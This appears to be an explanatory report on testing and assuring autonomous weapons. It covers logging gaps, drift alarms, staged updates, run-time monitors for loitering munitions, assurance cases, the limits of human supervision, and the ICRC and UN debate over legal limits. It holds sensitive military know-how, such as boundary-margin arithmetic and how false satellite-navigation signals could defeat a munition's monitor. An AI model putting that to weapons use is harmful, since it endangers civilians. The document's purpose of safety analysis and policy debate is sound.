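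Logs can omit important failures, and the F-35's had gaps besides in-flight resets. Gilmore told the Senate in 2016 that the programme did not track start-up failures in the same way as in-flight failures. In the first 30 flights with one new software version, crews had to switch aircraft or components off and on at least 27 times before take-off. A reliability figure covering only flight time would have excluded all of these. Years later, GAO found that faults in the F-35's data recording made it harder for engineers to trace the causes of other faults.

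Engineers can also look for drift, a gradual change in the data that reaches the model. They might record the brightness, contrast and typical object size in the training images, then raise an alarm when images from the field differ too much from those in training. This can warn a unit that the training data didn't cover the winter conditions it now faces. But an alarm doesn't show that the model is making mistakes, and the model can also make mistakes on images that don't trigger one. Crews would also learn to ignore the alarms if too many were false.

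Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The Army could first run the new software on a few vehicles without letting it control the gun, and compare its choices with those of the old version. It could then give the update to five vehicles out of 100 for a month. If each vehicle encounters 200 friendly drones in that time, that makes 1,000 encounters. At the old error rate of 0.1 per cent, the software would make about one mistake. A rise to 1 per cent would cause about ten, which should be noticeable, but a rise to 0.2 per cent would cause about two, too few to distinguish from chance.

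Retesting after each update would ideally include old recordings, new simulated scenes and a few live trials. The recordings should cover every use of the weapon, not just the one the update is for, because an update meant to improve detection from one view can worsen it from another, as happened with the retrained detectors in the French and Norwegian footage.

Monitoring works less well for weapons that destroy themselves. An anti-drone vehicle returns with its log, but a loitering munition has to transmit its data before it explodes, perhaps while the enemy is jamming the link. Flights in the worst conditions are therefore the most likely to leave no record. Weapons kept in storage until a war starts also produce almost no field data before then, and they may all be used in the first week.

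### Limits while the weapon is running

Engineers can put a simple program, called a run-time monitor, between a trained model and the weapon's controls instead of trying to prove that the model never makes a bad decision. The monitor allows the model's proposed action only if that action satisfies a few fixed rules. Otherwise the weapon does something safer, such as turning back or switching off its warhead.

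For a loitering munition, the rules might be that it must stay inside a marked area, may attack only during a 30-minute window, and may attack only objects that the recogniser labels as air-defence vehicles. The first two rules need very little code. Engineers can analyse that code completely, which they can't do with the model, and can test it just inside and just outside each boundary.

The boundary needs a margin. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres a second, the monitor checks its position once a second, and a turn takes three seconds. The munition could travel 160 metres towards the boundary before it has turned. If the measured position could also be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor must trigger the turn at least 210 metres from the boundary.

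Even a perfectly written monitor depends on the information it receives. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals could make the munition's computer calculate that it is inside the area when it is over a town. A faulty clock could extend the attack window. If jamming prevents the munition from determining its position reliably, a strict monitor will make it abandon the attack. That is safe for civilians but may make the weapon useless in the conditions for which the military bought it.

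The rule about target types is much weaker than the other two. If the recogniser labels a bus as an air-defence vehicle, the monitor will allow the attack because that label is permitted. A separate sensor could help, for example by checking that the target is emitting radar signals, but it could also make mistakes. No simple rule can establish whether a crew is surrendering or whether an attack is worth the risk to people nearby.

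The area and time limits still reduce risk because they leave fewer chances for a mistake. If a recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, it will make about ten mistakes among 1,000 vehicles on a busy road. In a patch of desert with an average of one civilian vehicle for every ten missions, the same recogniser will make about one mistake in 1,000 missions.

### An assurance case for a loitering munition

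An assurance case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Suppose the Army wants to use its munition against air-defence vehicles in a marked area of desert, and will accept at most one mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle per 1,000 missions. The argument could have these parts:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
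|---|---|---|
| The munition stays within its area and time limits | Analysis of the monitor's code, and live flights with jamming | False navigation signals |
| It attacks fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees | 299 varied live passes without a mistake | Vehicles or light unlike those in the trials |
| No common desert condition makes it much worse | A simulated search, with the worst cases repeated live | Details missing from the simulator |
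| It meets one civilian vehicle per ten missions on average | Surveillance before each launch | A newly busy road |
| The Army will notice if performance changes | Logs and staged updates | Lost links and unreported mistakes |

If the claims hold, the risk is at most 0.1 × 1 per cent, or one mistaken attack per 1,000 missions. To keep the risk that low where the munition would meet two civilian vehicles on each mission, the Army would need a recogniser with an error rate below 0.05 per cent. Proving that with live trials alone would take about 6,000 clean passes. Restricting the area therefore avoids about 5,700 trials, but it also means the munition can't be used in most of the places where people live.

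The calculation also shows that civilian traffic needs to be monitored. If bombing closes a nearby highway and traffic moves into the desert, the munition might meet 20 civilian vehicles per mission. The expected number of mistaken attacks would then rise 200-fold, to as many as one every five missions, even though the weapon had not changed. The case should therefore state the traffic level at which missions must stop and who must stop them.

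Writing down conditions like this might have helped in 1991. An assurance case for the Patriot would have had to state the Army's plan to move each battery every few hours. When the batteries stayed in one place for days, someone could have seen that the old evidence no longer applied, even without knowing about the clock error.

An assurance case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If the live trials and the simulator both use pictures from the same desert range, two rows of the table share a weakness. The people who write the case usually want approval, so they may not look hard for such overlaps. Contractors may not say which parts of a system use AI. CNAS recommends contracts that require them to disclose this, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". An independent reviewer also needs the raw results and the authority to reject the case. DOT&E had a similar role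 when it reviewed the JSE's 65 deficiencies before allowing the F-35's final trials to start.

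## How far does the record of past systems carry over to autonomous weapons?

The record of past systems gives good reason to expect that independent tests will find serious faults in autonomous weapons, but little reason to trust a weapon that passes. Nobody knows how many faults testers missed in past systems, and trained models can fail in ways that a short trial is unlikely to reveal.

### The argument from past systems

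The argument for applying the record to new weapons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Independent tests found serious faults in past complex systems after the developers had tested them.
2. Autonomous weapons share the causes of those faults.
3. Therefore independent tests will find serious faults in autonomous weapons too.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for large programmes. Developers already knew about some of the faults, but soldiers and hospital staff kept finding new ones in IBCS and MHS Genesis. There is much less evidence for small, simple weapons, because the oversight list is weighted towards large and difficult programmes.

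The second premise is true of most of the machine. An autonomous drone still has an engine and a radio, and soldiers still have to maintain it from a manual. The Remote Minehunting System failed mainly through ordinary breakdowns rather than bad decisions. Taking people out of the vehicle removes some causes of failure, but it also leaves no one aboard to restart a frozen computer. A cheap drone with few connections to other systems may have fewer faults of this kind than a fighter jet.

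Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a weapon can have serious faults that testers don't find because they lack a suitable range, enough staff or access to the trained model. But the conclusion is modest enough to hold even if testing is fairly poor. Suppose a weapon has ten serious faults, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of showing up in the trial. The testers have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. On average they will find three, and their chance of finding all ten is about six in a million.

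### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

One serious fault is enough to show that a weapon isn't ready, but to show that it is safe to field, testers need evidence that no dangerous faults remain or that any remaining ones rarely matter.

How strongly a pass indicates that a weapon is safe depends on the share of dangerous weapons that trials catch, which the record doesn't provide. Suppose half of 100 new weapons have a dangerous fault, the trial catches 80 per cent of those, and every sound weapon passes. Sixty weapons pass, and ten of them, or 17 per cent, are dangerous. Now suppose the faults are in trained recognisers and the trial catches only 30 per cent of the dangerous weapons. Of the 85 that pass, 35, or 41 per cent, are dangerous. The testers' reports on the 15 dangerous weapons they stopped would still look like proof that testing works.

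A weapon can also be judged "effective" without being safe to field. A loitering munition that destroys eight of every ten enemy tanks but occasionally attacks a bus might well meet that standard, because its unit can still accomplish the mission. The suitability verdict covers safety, but the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks.

Even when a weapon passes its trial, anyone claiming it is safe therefore also needs an upper limit on the rate of dangerous mistakes, reasons to think that the war will resemble the trial, and confirmation that troops have the version that was tested. An assurance case is one way to set this out.

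Engineers have long experience of similar rifles, and a soldier decides when to fire each shot. Autonomous weapons therefore call for more proof than rifles do, even if armies field rifles after trials no larger than these and nobody demands such proof for them.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

Autonomous weapons most closely resemble past systems in their integration and interfaces. They have to exchange data with radars, radios and command posts, just as IBCS and Aegis do. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

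The record helps least with faults that depend on data, because the public reports describe hardly any tests of trained components. Experience with older autonomous weapons doesn't fill this gap. According to the ICRC, militaries mostly use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Decades of good service by a ship's gun would therefore be little evidence of how well a munition that searches for vehicles near a town would work. CNAS warns that technical scores for one module may not match how well the whole system performs in operation.

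People have often limited the harm from faulty systems by working around the faults. Doctors worked overtime when Genesis was slow, and analysts combined intelligence by hand when DCGS-A couldn't. People have less chance to do this with autonomous weapons, because they can't work around a mistaken attack after it has happened.

Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not restore this protection. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose six drones each propose a target every two minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The operator can check four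 of the six proposals and must approve the other two unchecked, reject them or let them wait. The difference from past systems is one of degree, though, because the Patriot crews of 2003 also had little time.

Cheap autonomous weapons can be used in large numbers, so even a rare fault can cause many mistaken attacks. If a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 missions, a squadron that flies 1,000 missions a year will make about one mistaken attack a year. An army that launches 20,000 drones in a month with the same fault will make about 20 that month. But low cost also helps testers. They could use up 300 of those drones, or 1.5 per cent of the stock, in live trials, which would be unthinkable with fighters.

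**Frequent updates.** Each update makes earlier test results less relevant, but quick updates also let engineers correct a fault sooner.

### Strengthening independent testing

Defenders of the test office think the record shows that developers and buyers can't be left to judge their own weapons. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). He doubted that the Air Force's own test agency had enough influence to get faults fixed. His support is somewhat more credible because the office's reports could embarrass the programmes he was buying. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, used the phrase "No testers, no failures" to describe what he saw as the motive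 for the 2025 cuts.

POGO wants Congress to secure the office's money, staff and access to contractors. It also wants the office to oversee any programme the responsible committees ask it to. Amy Henninger declined to promise this at her confirmation hearing.

One of the better objections is that testing is a burden. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and once the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the testing office was valuable but "burdensome", that its scope had grown over the years, and that reducing it might make some sense. The burden would be proportionally heavier for cheap weapons. A $5 million trial would add a negligible amount to the cost of the F-35 program, but it would double the cost of 1,000 drones at $5,000 each.

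Defenders can reply that some of the work outside the office's legal duties is what autonomous weapons most need. Zacharias gave the example of seeking out new testing technologies, which he said the services lacked the people to do. Using one recogniser on several drones could also spread the cost of testing it, though each drone would still need some trials of its own.

### Fielding and fixing

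Advocates of speed see the same forty years as a history of weapons that arrived late and often still didn't work. Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable" in a January 2026 speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He argued that moving too slowly with military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". Some drone makers take a similar view and would rather crash early and often during development.

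Fielding a system and fixing it later works only if someone notices the fault. Some officials in GAO's survey of military AI didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems, though Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. The Patriot failure at Dhahran is a harder case for advocates of fast fielding, because the correction arrived a day after the failure.

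Advocates can answer that delay also kills people, and that soldiers who died because a useful weapon was still being tested don't appear in test reports. They could also start with uses in which a mistake does little harm, such as shooting down drones over an empty stretch of sea. That is a good argument for those uses, but it doesn't justify using untested target-recognition software near a village, because a later software update can't undo an attack on civilians.

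### Testing from the start

Reformers such as CNAS think the record mostly shows good testing done too late. They want operators to work alongside developers early in a programme, and testers, operators and programme offices to keep revising the measures of success as the design and the mission change. CNAS also suggests identifying difficult systems by traits that make them hard to test, instead of relying on broad definitions of AI or on what vendors report. A drone whose behaviour depends heavily on its training data would then get extra attention early, regardless of how its maker described it.

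Testers who spend years helping to build a weapon may become reluctant to fail it, and revising the measures is an easy way to avoid doing so. Suppose the anti-drone vehicle must recognise 95 per cent of hostile drones but recognises only 88 per cent. The programme could change the requirement to 95 per cent of drones within two kilometres, and the vehicle might then pass. The change could be sensible if the gun can't reach any further, but it could also conceal a failure.

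An independent office could approve such changes and run a last trial with data that the programme has never had access to. The reformers' proposals don't rule this out, so they are compatible with a strong test office. The office would need more staff, because it would have to follow the programme from the beginning and still stay independent enough to judge it.

### Legal limits

The ICRC holds that the user of a weapon must be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty, and its case doesn't depend on the American test record. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing", which the laws of war already forbid. It thinks this probably applies to weapons that keep learning during an attack and to complex swarms whose behaviour people can only describe with probabilities. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable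 autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest by target, area, duration and circumstances of use.

Landmines are the ICRC's main precedent. A mine detects a person or vehicle and explodes without further human intervention, so the ICRC regards it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States first tried to control mines with fences, monitoring and time limits, and most later banned anti-personnel mines. Mines also show why passing a test can be irrelevant, since a mine that explodes every time someone steps on it is perfectly reliable and kills civilians for that reason.

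Critics can object that every weapon is partly unpredictable. Gunners know how widely artillery shells scatter, but not where each one will land. If trials showed that an autonomous munition attacked the wrong object once in 100 missions, a commander could weigh that risk without understanding its AI model, just as gunners use a table of errors.

But an average can badly misstate the risk on the next mission. Suppose the munition never makes a mistake in open country but makes one on 20 per cent of missions near farms. If 5 per cent of missions are near farms, the average is still one mistake in 100, while a commander about to launch near a farm faces a risk of one in five. Gunners also choose where and when their shells land, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when. Better testing could reveal the danger near farms, so this reply is strongest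 against weapons whose mistakes follow no pattern testers can find.

### Legal reviews and the United Nations talks

Countries that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers must consider how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected use, and for a trained model they depend largely on test results to judge this. The ICRC argues that a state must repeat the review if learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A vehicle whose target-recognition model changed every month might then need 12 reviews a year, each with new evidence.

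A review is also reliable only if it correctly assumes how the weapon will be used, and the Army's assumptions about the Patriot were wrong in 1991. The ICRC supports rigorous reviews but considers them insufficient alone, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was the December 2025 negotiating draft from United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also advised states to test these weapons with realistic simulations, to review significant changes, and to stop a weapon from significantly altering its own mission through real-time learning. The draft set no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so two countries could have interpreted the same test results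 differently.

A later draft, from July 2026, had stronger language. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it included testing in realistic and variable environments and a requirement that the weapon's targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the measures for reducing risk depended on being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The July draft therefore shows what the group discussed, but it isn't a reliable guide to what the group agreed.

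Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. The review conference in November then failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, a failure the ICRC (2026) said it regretted. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

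### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the four groups comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

| Question | "Yes" would favour | "No" would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Do units notice and report faults soon after a weapon enters service? | Fielding and fixing | More testing beforehand |
| Does waiting for repairs usually cost more lives than the faults would? | Fielding and fixing | More testing beforehand |
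| Do testers who work with developers for years still report bad results? | Testing from the start | A separate final trial |
| Can testers predict how often a trained model will fail in new conditions? | Relying on tests | Legal limits |
| Can one person supervising several weapons stop a mistaken attack? | Wider use under supervision | Legal limits |

The answers may differ between weapons. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles at sea could reasonably come under different rules from a munition that searches for vehicles in a city.

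Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because no trial can determine how many mistaken attacks are acceptable in exchange for a faster or more effective weapon. The ICRC also has ethical concerns about machines that target people, which a good test score wouldn't remove.
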